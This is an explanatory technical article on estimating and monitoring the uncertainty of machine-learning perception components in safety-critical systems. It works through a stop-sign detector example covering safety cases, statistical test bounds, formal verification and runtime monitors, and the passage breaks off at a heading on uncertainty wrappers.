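# Combining runtime checks to handle uncertainty in machine-learning components of safety-critical systems

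## What is uncertain in a machine-learning component

In a machine-learning component, an algorithm works out the behaviour from example data instead of a programmer writing the rules. Driverless cars use learned components to recognise signs and pedestrians, and aircraft engineers are trying them out for finding a runway during landing. These systems are safety-critical, meaning that a wrong output can injure or kill someone, and every learned component gives wrong outputs some of the time. Testing before release shows roughly how often this happens, but not which future outputs will be wrong.

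Engineers therefore add runtime monitors, which are checks that accept or reject each input or output of the component while the system operates. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) treats monitors as a form of fault tolerance, in which engineers assume that faults will occur and try to keep them from causing harm. In its example of a factory robot that must not hit anyone, a monitor compares the robot's braking distance with the distance that a laser measures to the nearest obstacle. This check needs no learning because the laser directly measures the quantity in the rule. No instrument directly measures whether a stop sign is present, so a monitor for a learned component has to rely on indirect evidence of trouble. Different kinds of trouble come with different evidence, so one monitor is rarely enough.

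### The stop-sign component

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) uses the deliberately simple example of a car that has to stop at every junction with a stop sign. A machine-learning component determines whether a camera image contains a stop sign. The component includes the learned model, which produces the answer, and any checks packaged with the model, which can attach a warning to that answer. The component is intended for use on public streets in Germany.

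The model can report a sign that does not exist or miss one that does. A false report makes the car stop needlessly, which annoys the passengers and may surprise the driver behind. If the model misses a sign, the car may cross the junction without stopping. Only a missed sign counts as a safety-related failure in this example, and Kläs and colleagues count it as a failure of the component only when it comes without a warning, since a warning lets the car slow down or switch to a simpler method. Their illustrative target is a probability below 0.002 for a missed sign without a warning. Such a miss does not necessarily cause an accident, because the car may have other sources of information, such as a map.

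### A behaviour nobody wrote down

A component that recognises stop signs is hard to specify completely. The description "a red octagon bearing the word STOP" fails on a sign that has faded or is half hidden by a branch, and it wrongly includes a sign printed on an advertisement. This difficulty is largely why engineers use machine learning. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) observes that learned components do particularly well on tasks for which a concise specification is difficult or impossible to write, and that data then replaces the specification. The training images and their labels fix the right answer for a finite number of cases, and the training algorithm determines how the component responds to all others, without anyone having chosen those responses. *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (Kläs, 2018) concludes that people can specify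 the expected behaviour only in part and cannot assure it in every case.

The conditions in which a component operates are also hard to list. Rueß and Burton write of an "open context", an environment too varied for anyone to define the right behaviour under every set of conditions. They cite the fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode, caused by a rare combination of four factors: a white truck, a brightly lit sky behind it, and the truck's height and angle relative to the car. A requirements document would probably not have included that combination, and a test set might easily have lacked it too. This complicates certification, because established standards such as ISO 26262 for cars and DO-178C for aircraft software were developed for systems whose correct behaviour engineers could fully specify before operation. Rueß and Burton conclude that these standards do not readily apply to learned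 systems.

### High confidence in a wrong answer

Most neural networks that classify images attach a score between 0 and 1 to each answer. The score can be read as the probability of being right if the network is well calibrated, so that, for example, about 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are correct. Research on earlier networks found them systematically overconfident, and many people now believe this of neural networks in general. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) shows that it does not always hold. The paper compares three recent image classifiers with three older ones on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and on 97 altered or harder versions of it. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, the recent models were underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their scores implied. As the pictures became less like the training data, confidence generally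 rose relative to accuracy, and the older models went from overconfident to extremely overconfident. The score may therefore be too high or, more safely, too low, depending on the model and on conditions that change as a car drives.

Even a well-calibrated score does not show whether a particular answer is correct, because calibration is a property of averages. Among a thousand answers with a score of 0.99, about ten should be wrong, and the score does not distinguish them from the others.

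A missed stop sign is especially hard for a monitor to catch when the component is an object detector, a common design that draws boxes around the objects it finds and gives each box a score. The detector draws no box around a sign it misses, so the monitor has no low score to react to. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) describes such models as often overconfident in equating "no object" with a safe area. A component that answers yes or no for the whole image can at least attach a score to its "no".

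### Fit, input quality and scope

*Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) gives a working definition of uncertainty as the likelihood that some information from the model is wrong. Kläs and Vollmer sorted the causes of uncertainty into three layers, which they drew like those of an onion.

Model fit is at the core of this uncertainty. A model may miss an undamaged stop sign in a sharp picture taken on a German street at noon. Nothing about the image or the place explains such a miss. It happens because the model only approximates the relation between images and signs. Statisticians split this error into bias (the model is too simple for the relation), variance (the model depends too heavily on the particular training images) and an irreducible remainder. More training data can lower the variance. A more complex model can lower the bias but raises the variance, so developers look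 for a balance between the two.

Poor input quality adds to this uncertainty. The same sign may appear in fog, against a low sun or through a dirty lens. Kläs attributes to input quality any uncertainty in a situation that model fit does not explain. Training tends to discard the fact that an image has low resolution, because that fact does not help to recognise the sign. It does help a person judge whether to trust the answer, and a separate check can use it for the same purpose.

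The outermost layer is use outside the intended scope. Kläs gives as a possible scope all valid traffic signs in Germany as perceived from passenger cars in 2016, which specifies a place and a time as well as a kind of object. A car that crosses into France leaves that scope. A car that stays in Germany may also leave it, since Germany introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 traffic signs in 2017. If the stop sign were redesigned, for example, the model would encounter a sign that appeared in no earlier test image.

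Each layer needs a different remedy. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) uses testing for model fit and a separate model of image quality for poor input. A scope check can be as simple as comparing the car's GPS position with the borders of Germany. The boundary between layers depends partly on how the engineers defined the scope. For example, an image taken in dense fog is a scope problem if the scope excludes dense fog; otherwise it is a quality problem, and the tests should include such images.

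### Chance and ignorance

A much older division separates aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) gives the usual test, which is that more information can reduce only epistemic uncertainty. If a low sun washes out an image so thoroughly that a stop sign and a round no-entry sign would produce the same pixels, the uncertainty is aleatory, because no further training would let a model tell the two apart from that image. If a sign is half covered in snow and the model was trained only on summer images, the uncertainty is epistemic. The image still contains enough information to identify the sign, and training on winter images would probably fix the problem.

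The three layers do not correspond exactly to these two kinds of uncertainty. Model fit involves both, since the irreducible remainder is chance while bias and variance are ignorance. Poor input quality is mostly chance once the camera has taken the picture, but partly ignorance if the training data contained little fog. Use outside the scope is ignorance. According to *Machine Learning* (2025), a review, however, researchers in the field usually use "epistemic uncertainty" to mean uncertainty about a model's parameters after training, and an estimate of that may not reflect the fact that the car is in the wrong country.

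Some researchers doubt the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that two categories are too few for the many concepts machine learning needs. Whether uncertainty is irreducible also depends on the information available. A second image, taken ten metres further on, may settle what the washed-out image could not. The three layers are more useful for choosing checks because each points to something measurable.

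### Before release and in operation

Kläs and colleagues point out that the software is deterministic, so the same input in the same state always gives the same output. Failure is still a matter of probability because chance determines which images the model receives on the road. A fault is in the model from the day of release, and the probability of failure is the probability that the model receives an image that triggers the fault.

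Before release, testers run the component on labelled images and count its errors, which gives an average error rate over a sample. That rate applies on the road only to the extent that the sample resembles what the car will meet. In operation, a monitor has the image and details such as fog and GPS position, but no label, so it must judge the component's answer without the correct one to compare it with.

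A model's overall error rate is a poor guide to the uncertainty of a single output, and *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* calls it naive to use that rate for every output. Suppose that a tenth of the test images show fog, and that the model misses one traffic sign in ten in fog and one in a thousand otherwise. Its overall error rate is then about one in a hundred, which is roughly ten times too low for images with fog and ten times too high for the rest.

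Kläs also notes that an uncertainty estimate for a single output cannot be checked against the truth, as the output itself can. If a monitor rates an answer as 10% likely to be wrong and the answer turns out to be right, that result neither confirms nor refutes the rating. Checking the rating requires a large group of answers with similar ratings. The monitor must therefore be tested too, and the evidence about it is again an average.

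### Three regions of the input space

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, picture all possible inputs as a plane and draw three overlapping regions on it. The operational design domain, or ODD, holds every input that fits the specified operating conditions, such as place, weather, speed and light. (Kläs and colleagues use the term for what they otherwise call the application scope.) The training distribution holds inputs of the sort that the training data represents, and anything beyond it is out-of-distribution. The model's scope holds the inputs that this particular model gets right. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define it as

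D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

where f(x) is the model's answer to the input x and Ω(x) is the true answer. An out-of-model-scope input is one that the model gets wrong, however ordinary it looks.

| Image of a stop sign | Within the ODD? | Like the training data? | Model's answer | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean sign, German street, noon | Yes | Yes | Sign | Ordinary success |
| Another clean sign, similar street, noon | Yes | Yes | No sign | In-distribution error |
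| Sign half under snow, training images all from summer | Yes | No | Sign | Successful generalisation |
| The same snowy sign, given to a different model | Yes | No | No sign | Out-of-distribution and out-of-model-scope |
| Sign in France | No | Perhaps | Either | ODD violation |

Dario and colleagues draw the training distribution inside the ODD because developers generally collect training data to represent an ODD written beforehand. They also draw the model's scope inside the ODD because nobody should give the model inputs from outside it. They acknowledge that both are simplifications. For example, a model trained in Germany may well recognise French stop signs, which are also red octagons, although no German test result supports relying on it to do so. In Dario and colleagues' own experiment, the runway images fitted the drawing only after they had removed more than a third of the training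 set for lying outside the ODD.

The edge of the training distribution is the hardest to locate. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of test pictures in steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% on the originals to 80%, 55% and then 38%, but nothing in that series marks the point at which the pictures become out-of-distribution. The edge of the model's scope is sharp by definition, but finding it requires the true answer, which is unavailable in operation. Guérin and colleagues argue that this edge is still the one that matters, because a monitor's purpose is to reject wrong answers and unfamiliarity is only a proxy for them. This seems right for safety, since a monitor that perfectly recognised unfamiliar inputs would accept the in-distribution error in the table and reject the successful generalisation. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adds that even the training set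 often contains images the model gets wrong.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses the term "scope" differently. It defines an input as out of model scope when the model's internal representation lacks the features its prediction relies on. By that definition, the model can still give a wrong answer for an input that is within scope.

### The safety case

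Developers must persuade others that such a component is safe enough for the road, usually with a safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* defines this as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system "is safe for a given application in a given operating environment". Unlike a prescriptive standard, which lists the steps developers must follow, a safety case presents evidence about the finished product. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the United Nations regulation of 24 June 2026 on driverless vehicles as built around a safety-case approach. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk and must keep monitoring them after deployment.

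A miniature safety case for the stop-sign component might claim that, on German public streets, the component misses fewer than two stop signs in a thousand without a warning. The argument would be that the model's miss rate, minus the rate of misses that the monitors flag, plus an allowance for driving outside Germany, stays below that figure. The evidence would be a test on labelled images of German stop signs, a count of the misses that the monitors flagged in that test, and fleet records of where the cars have driven. An assessor could then question whether the test images include winter conditions, whether the labels are correct, and whether last year's journeys are a fair guide to next year's.

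## Set a failure target and find what testing leaves open

The target of 0.002 is illustrative. In a real project, engineers have to derive the target from the tolerable accident rate for the whole car. They can then ask how far a test can show that the component meets it.

### From accident rate to component target

Regulators differ on how to decide what risk is acceptable. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) lists several principles. French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. Another principle is that a new system must not add significantly to the risk of death in the population group with the lowest natural death rate. British practice requires developers to reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which yields no number, so Kläs and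 colleagues use it alongside a numerical target. Dong and colleagues consider average human performance a promising benchmark for many learned systems.

Engineers then work down from the system to the component. Dong and colleagues start with a hazard and operability study, in which experts apply guide words such as "too late" or "wrong value" to each data flow in the system and record the possible causes and consequences of each deviation. One of their examples is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and cables. If its object detector passes a wrong value to the path planner, the vehicle may come too close to a pipeline. A fault tree then connects this event, at the top, to component failures at the bottom. An AND gate joins failures that must coincide to cause harm, and an OR gate joins failures that can each cause it alone. Given a tolerable probability for the top event,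 engineers look for practical component failure probabilities that satisfy it, often over several rounds.

Some invented numbers show how this could work for the stop-sign component. Suppose that a car meets 1,000 stop signs a year and that one collision in 10,000 car-years is tolerable. That is one collision in ten million stop signs. A collision happens only if the component misses the sign without a warning, the car's map also lacks the sign, and a crossing vehicle cannot avoid the car. If the map lacks one sign in 100, and such a vehicle is present at one junction in 200, the component's failure probability p must satisfy

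p × 0.01 × 0.005 ≤ 0.0000001,

which gives p ≤ 0.002.

The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. A temporary roadworks sign is probably missing from the map and may also look unlike the signs in the training data, so the model may miss it too. If the map lacked one in ten of the signs that the model misses, the same accident rate would require a target of 0.0002. Testing the component alone would not reveal this dependence.

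The tolerable rate may also be hard to find. Dong and colleagues wanted to compare their underwater vehicle with human divers and remote operators, but noted that statistics on human performance may be lacking and urged the industry to collect them.

### What 100,000 images can show

Kläs and colleagues imagine a test on 100,000 images that all contain a stop sign, since only missed signs count towards the target. A model that misses exactly 0.2% of signs would miss 200 on average. But a model slightly worse than the target could miss only 190 by chance, so the pass mark has to be well below 200.

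How far below depends on the confidence level, which Kläs and colleagues set at 99.99%. At this level, a model whose true miss rate equals the target should pass at most one test in 10,000. If the images are independent, the number of misses X follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of k or fewer misses in n images is

P(X ≤ k) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k,

where p is the true miss rate and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of n. For n = 100,000 and p = 0.002, this chance is about 0.0001 at k = 149. Kläs and colleagues accordingly require fewer than 149 misses.

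Engineers can also run the calculation in reverse: after a test with k misses, they find the value of p at which the probability of k or fewer misses is 0.0001. This is the upper confidence bound on the miss rate, and the model passes if the bound is no higher than 0.002. The 99.99% confidence level is how often the procedure gives a bound at or above the true miss rate, not the probability that this particular model is safe.

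The safety margin also excludes some models that meet the target. A model with a true miss rate of 0.0018, for example, would pass only about one test in a hundred. Smaller tests need a wider margin. To pass a test with 10,000 images, a model can miss at most five signs, a quarter of the target rate, and with about 4,600 images it can miss none.

Wrong labels further reduce the number of misses the test can allow. An image that is hard to label is often hard for the model too. If a branch almost hides a sign, both the annotator and the model may overlook it, and the test then counts the model's miss as correct. Kläs and colleagues therefore assume the worst case, in which every wrong label hides a miss. If 0.1% of labels may be wrong, hidden misses could account for half of the target. The measured miss rate must then stay below 0.001 with the same confidence, which allows fewer than 64 misses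 instead of 149.

Use outside the intended scope takes up another share. Nobody can test representatively for everything a car might meet outside its scope, so Kläs and colleagues count every such case as a failure. The total failure probability is then at most

p_test × (1 − p_out) + p_out,

where p_test is the upper bound from the test and p_out is the share of use outside the scope. If p_out is 0.0005, p_test must be below (0.002 − 0.0005) / (1 − 0.0005), or about 0.0015. This limit applies to the bound and not to the raw miss rate. On 100,000 images it allows little more than 100 misses.

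With both allowances, the bound must be below 0.0005, which permits about 25 misses. To support a claim that it misses fewer than one sign in 500 on the road, the model may then miss only one in 4,000 in the test. Kläs and colleagues extend the formula to give credit for misses that monitors flag, which recovers part of this margin.

The estimate of p_out has a weaker basis than the count of misses. It comes from fleet records and expert judgement, because a purely statistical estimate is usually impossible. Kläs and colleagues ask experts to be pessimistic enough to match the stated confidence level, but probably no one could check a judgement to one part in 10,000.

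### What the test takes for granted

The calculation is valid only for images that were not used to develop the model. If the model fails the test and developers retrain it and test it again on the same images, they gradually fit the model to those images, and the bound no longer holds.

The images must also be independent. Kläs and colleagues name autocorrelation, the similarity of neighbouring data points, as one threat to independence. Suppose the 100,000 images are video frames, 100 for each of 1,000 signs, and the model tends to miss a sign in all of its frames or in none. The test then contains little more than 1,000 independent observations. Even a perfect result on 1,000 independent images could not support a target of 0.002 at this confidence level.

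The sample must also represent conditions on the road. A model might miss one sign in 1,000 in clear weather and one in 100 in snow. If 2% of the test images show snow, the model will miss about 118 signs and pass. In a month when snow affects 15% of the signs on the road, its miss rate is 0.00235, above the target. Developers can easily make this mistake because they often balance their data across categories so that the model performs well in each one. Dong and colleagues therefore estimate an operational profile, the probability of each kind of input in actual use, and weight the test evidence by it.

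Finally, the world must stay as it was when the developers collected the images. Kläs and colleagues treat p_out as growing over time, as signs, buildings and road users change. If p_out reached 0.002, it would use up the whole target, and no test result on the old images would be good enough.

### Rates too low to test

Testing can show that a system meets a target of 0.002, but many safety targets are far lower. The best possible test result is no failures. A system that fails each trial with probability p passes n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives an upper bound on p of about 3/n at 95% confidence, known as the rule of three. At 99.99% confidence, the bound is about 9.2/n.

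In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, of the RAND Corporation, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. To show with 95% confidence that the cars cause no more deaths per mile than American drivers, a fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. For the most critical aircraft functions, the usual target is one failure in a billion hours. Showing this with the same confidence would take three billion hours without failure, which is more than 340,000 years for a single unit. Strictly, the count starts again whenever developers retrain the model, because the new model may fail on different inputs.

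Butler and Finelli reached this conclusion for conventional software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They found that statistical methods would need exorbitant amounts of testing, and that extrapolating from the rate at which developers remove bugs does not avoid the problem. They extended the conclusion to fault-tolerant software, which runs several separately programmed versions, because engineers cannot simply assume that the versions fail independently. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood likewise describes the reliability that anyone can justify scientifically as relatively modest.

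A fault tree divides a very low accident rate among several parts, giving each a target failure rate that is high enough to test. This again assumes that the parts fail independently, so engineers need evidence about how often they fail together.

### Robustness testing

A model may respond differently to slightly altered versions of the images in its test set. In robustness testing, developers alter an image slightly and check whether the model's answer changes. They may search for the most harmful alteration or sample many at random. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that a harmful alteration may exist even if the search does not find one.

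Dong and colleagues prefer sampling. They argue that every practical application has some acceptable level of risk, so it is more useful to know what proportion of altered images the model gets wrong than whether it gets any wrong. Their method estimates this proportion around many images and weights each by how often similar inputs occur in use.

High robustness does not imply high accuracy. Dong and colleagues note that a classifier that answers "dog" to every picture is perfectly robust but useless. They also trained a wheeled robot to detect five kinds of traffic sign. When they trained the detector on deliberately perturbed images to make it more robust, its mean average precision, a standard score for detectors, fell from 0.98 to about 0.81. They warn that trading accuracy for robustness in this way can make the component less reliable overall.

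Testers of conventional software also measure coverage, the share of a program's statements that their tests execute. Researchers have adapted this idea to neural networks by counting how many neurons a test set activates. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) doubt the value of this measure because a neuron lacks the clear meaning that a program variable has. High coverage may therefore be unrelated to the property the testers care about.

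### Formal verification

According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), a test checks one input, whereas formal verification can prove that a property holds for every input in a specified region. The property most often verified is local robustness, which means that the network gives the correct answer for every image x within a distance ε of a correctly labelled image x₀. The verification program tries either to find a counterexample in that region or to prove that none exists.

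This works well when a network has few inputs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has five inputs and 300 neurons, and three programs settled all 186 questions about them. With so few inputs, engineers may not need a proof. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a method that compares a network with a lookup table at every point of a discretised input space and stores each deviation. According to the same paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency accepts that theoretical bounds on how well large networks generalise are typically too loose. An exhaustive comparison makes such bounds unnecessary, but it is impossible for camera images, since even a 64-by-64-pixel picture has 12,288 colour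 values.

The competition also included networks that recognise German traffic signs. The organisers posed 45 problems, using three networks, three images for each, and five limits on how far each pixel value could change. No program proved a network robust in any of them. The most successful program found counterexamples in 36, although two of the three networks classified more than 95% of German test images correctly. Much of the difficulty therefore came from the fragility of the networks, not from the verification programs. A counterexample does not show how often a car would meet such an image, so the result is little help in estimating the miss rate on the road.

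Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this has a drawback. Ladner and colleagues describe a classifier trained this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. It classified 83.5% of test images correctly, but the best verification program could prove the answer robust for only 66.0%, even with changes to each pixel value limited to 2/255 of its range. Another 6.6% of cases remained undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

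*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) states that existing verification programs can handle only relatively small networks. But size alone does not determine whether a network can be verified. The competition's winner proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, although some of these properties allowed only one pixel to change. It also proved 66 of 72 properties of a much reduced object detector. Each of these properties was that at least one box would still identify the object after a small disturbance. Such a proof is directly relevant to a missed sign, but this detector took images of only 52 by 52 pixels.

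The proven regions are also tiny compared with the changes a car meets. In one set of indoor object-recognition problems, the camera could move by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Fog, snow and a bent signpost alter an image far more, and engineers have no formula for all of these changes. Verification therefore usually covers small regions around images that people have already labelled, and most conditions on the road remain unverified.

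A proof also depends on the program that produced it being correct. Eight of the 13 programs in the competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and the winner did so once. Proving a property does not guarantee good performance either. *Vancomycert* (2026) presents a drug-delivery system whose network satisfies a formal specification, but the developers built it to demonstrate the method, so they did not evaluate the network's performance.

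Bensalem and colleagues conclude that developers should aim for statistical guarantees, because failures of learned models are too easy to find to presume the models are perfect. But these guarantees hold only on average, over an assumed set of conditions. Runtime monitors can react to individual images, but they also have gaps. The table shows what each technique leaves open for each source of uncertainty, and every column has gaps.

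| Source of uncertainty | Gap left by statistical testing | Gap left by robustness testing and formal verification | Gap left by a runtime monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model fit: a clear sign that the model misses | Gives an average miss rate but does not identify the next miss | Covers only small changes around selected images | May find nothing unusual in the image |
| Input quality: fog, glare or a dirty lens | Gives the wrong rate if the test contains too little fog | Rarely covers changes as large as real fog | Can warn of fog but cannot tell whether the model missed a sign |
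| Use outside the scope: a road in France | Has no representative images, so every case counts as a failure | Has no agreed region or correct answers to check | Can detect the border by GPS but may overlook other departures |
| Change over time: a redesigned sign | Describes the roads as they were when developers collected the images | Proves a property that may no longer be the right one | May not react if the new sign resembles familiar objects |
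| Wrong labels | Can count a miss as a correct answer | Can prove that the model reliably gives the wrong answer | Inherits the errors if developers tuned it on the same labels |

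## Estimate how likely each output is to be wrong

A test before release gives one miss rate for a whole set of images, but a runtime monitor has to judge the image that the camera has just taken. It can draw on evidence from the model itself, using the score the model attaches to its answer, the disagreement between several versions of the model, or the values inside its layers. Dario and colleagues call all monitors of this kind out-of-model-scope monitors. Most of them produce a number without any guarantee that it is right. Uncertainty wrappers and conformal prediction come with guarantees, but those guarantees depend on how closely conditions on the road match the data the methods were built on.

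### The score and its calibration

The last layer of a classifier produces one number, called a logit, for each possible answer. The softmax function turns the logits z₁ to z_K into positive scores that add up to 1:

score_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j), summed over all K answers.

If the stop-sign model produces a logit of 3 for "sign" and 1 for "no sign", the score for "sign" is about 0.88. The simplest monitor, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline in 2017, rejects any answer whose score is below a threshold. Such scores are often overconfident, and *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* attributes this to the training data, which the model already fits well.

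Developers can correct the scores afterwards with fresh labelled images. A common method, temperature scaling, divides all logits by a single number T, chosen so that the scores match the accuracy on those images. With T = 2, the logits in the example become 1.5 and 0.5, and the score for "sign" falls to 0.73. Engineers can then choose the threshold as a probability of error. However, with two possible answers, temperature scaling never changes which of two images has the more doubtful answer, so a threshold on the corrected score separates right from wrong answers no better than a threshold on the original one.

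A good estimate must also vary from case to case. Researchers often measure both qualities with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the estimated probability of an error and the outcome (1 for an error, 0 for a correct answer). Lower is better, and the score splits into three parts:

Brier score = variance − resolution + unreliability.

Variance depends only on how often the model is wrong. Resolution increases as the estimates better distinguish risky cases from safe ones. Unreliability is the calibration error. An estimator that gives every image the average error rate has no calibration error but also no resolution, so it is useless as a monitor. For safety, the worst part of unreliability is overconfidence, the part caused by underestimating the error rate.

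In an object detector, the score is usually the product of two numbers: the probability that a box contains any object and the probability of the object's class. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues note in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) that this product can overestimate or underestimate the true uncertainty and has no statistical guarantee.

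### Ensembles and dropout

A deep ensemble can show how much a score depends on chance in training, which a single network's score cannot. Developers train several networks for the same task from different random starting points, run all of them on each image, and compare the scores. For example, if five networks give "sign" scores of 0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.8, the average is 0.6, and the wide spread suggests that the training data was not enough to determine how such an image should be scored. If all five gave 0.6, the average would be the same, but the more likely explanation would be that the image itself is ambiguous.

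Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar spread from a single network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them, and developers normally disable it afterward. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) describes how leaving it on makes repeated runs on the same image give a distribution of answers.

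Both methods are about ten years old and still in use. *Credal Wrapper of Model Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation in Classification* (2024) describes deep ensembles as the state-of-the-art baseline but warns of problems when only a few networks or runs are averaged. Adding networks or runs increases computing time. Five networks take roughly five times as much as one, which Zouzou and colleagues consider a serious drawback for real-time use. According to *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, neither method gives estimates with statistical guarantees.

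Agreement between the networks is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all of them learned from the same images. If those images were all from summer, all five networks may miss the same snow-covered sign with high confidence, and the spread will be small. An ensemble is therefore better at catching errors caused by chance in training than errors caused by the training data.

A network can also learn to estimate a margin of error for each number it predicts. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) does this for points on a runway, which software uses to calculate the aircraft's position and attitude. It combines the margins with a technique from satellite navigation, in which a receiver looks for faulty signals by checking whether redundant measurements agree. Four runway corners, for example, give eight image coordinates,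 but an aircraft's position and attitude have only six unknowns. If no position and attitude fit all eight coordinates to within the estimated margins, at least one point is probably wrong, and the monitor can reject the output. The paper reports well-calibrated margins of less than a pixel. But this check cannot detect an error that shifts all the points consistently, as would happen if the network found the wrong runway.

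### Ranges of internal values

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling published a box-abstraction monitor in 2020 that checks values inside the network. Developers run the network on its training images, keep only the cases it gets right, and record the values of the units in one layer. They group similar cases into clusters and note each unit's lowest and highest value within each cluster. The ranges for a cluster form a box with one dimension per unit. In operation, the monitor accepts an output if the layer's values fall inside at least one box. For example, if the first unit's values were between 0.2 and 1.1 in every cluster, the monitor would reject an output for which that unit had a value of 1.4. The check takes only a few comparisons and requires no retraining.

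Dario and colleagues tested such a monitor in 2026 on a small runway detector that made errors on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic test images. The monitor rejected about one in five of the incorrect outputs (4.0% of all images). It also rejected correct outputs on 6.6% of all images, so more than half of its alarms were false.

The monitor performed worse on damaged images. Under the heaviest random noise, the detector was wrong on 81.6% of the images, and the monitor caught only about one error in 17. Under the strongest brightening, it caught about a third of the errors. Dario and colleagues attribute this weakness to the monitor's dependence on the model, since whatever disturbs the model also disturbs the values the monitor uses. Like a score threshold, the monitor also can't catch objects the detector misses, because there is no box to check.

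### Predictors trained on failures

Developers can also train a second model to recognise situations where the first one fails. This requires examples of failures, which Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) produced by degrading good images in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*. They started with 4,110 pictures of German speed-limit signs and a classifier that recognised 98% of them. They added haze, by mixing each pixel with a fog colour, and blur, by averaging each pixel with its neighbours. They used five strengths of each, and applying all 25 combinations to every picture produced 102,750 images.

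The classifier's accuracy was at least 70% on 15 of the 25 degraded sets, between 40% and 70% on seven, and below 40% on three. Vardal and colleagues trained a second network, the monitor, to predict from a single image which group its set belonged to. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 60% for always choosing the largest group. The 92% may be somewhat too high, because the random split could have put differently degraded copies of the same picture into both the training and the test data. Every image in a set has the same label, whether or not the classifier recognised the sign in it, so the monitor estimates how difficult the conditions are. It would accept a clear image of a sign that the classifier misclassifies.

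Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, labelled individual images instead. They counted an image as unsafe if YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, missed at least one person in it. Their monitor compares a description of the image from the detector's internal layers with one from DINO, a general-purpose vision network that learned from unlabelled images. Two trained encoders reduce each description to 64 numbers, which define a direction, and the monitor calculates the cosine of the angle between the two directions. Training makes the angle small when the detector found everyone and large when it missed someone. In operation, an angle above a fixed limit triggers an alarm.

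Zimmermann and colleagues set the limit so that 5% of safe images in a validation set caused a false alarm. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people without the monitor and 84.5% of the people in the images the monitor accepted. Rejecting images at random would not have changed the original rate. Three older monitors that detect unusual internal values raised it only to 65.1–65.5%, which supports Guérin and colleagues' earlier finding that unfamiliarity is a poor proxy for error.

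Using the angle contributed little to this result, since an ordinary classification layer in its place gave 83.7%. A predictor trained on the same labels but using only DINO's description reached 69.1%, so most of the improvement seems to come from combining the two descriptions and training on labelled failures.

The gain was much smaller on unfamiliar images. In images with rain, snow or fog, the share of people found rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. Across six unfamiliar kinds of image, including cartoons, sketches and tattoos, it rose from 29.1% to 34.2% on average. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for both familiar and unfamiliar images, but its results table does not support that figure for the unfamiliar ones. The 5% false-alarm rate applies only to the validation set, because Zimmermann and colleagues kept the same limit for the unfamiliar images.

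Even on familiar photographs, the detector missed 15.5% of the people in accepted images. Many people in everyday photographs are small or partly hidden, so this rate does not apply to stop signs, but it is far above 0.2%. The monitor must also run DINO alongside the detector, and Zimmermann and colleagues leave the resulting delay for future work.

### Uncertainty wrappers

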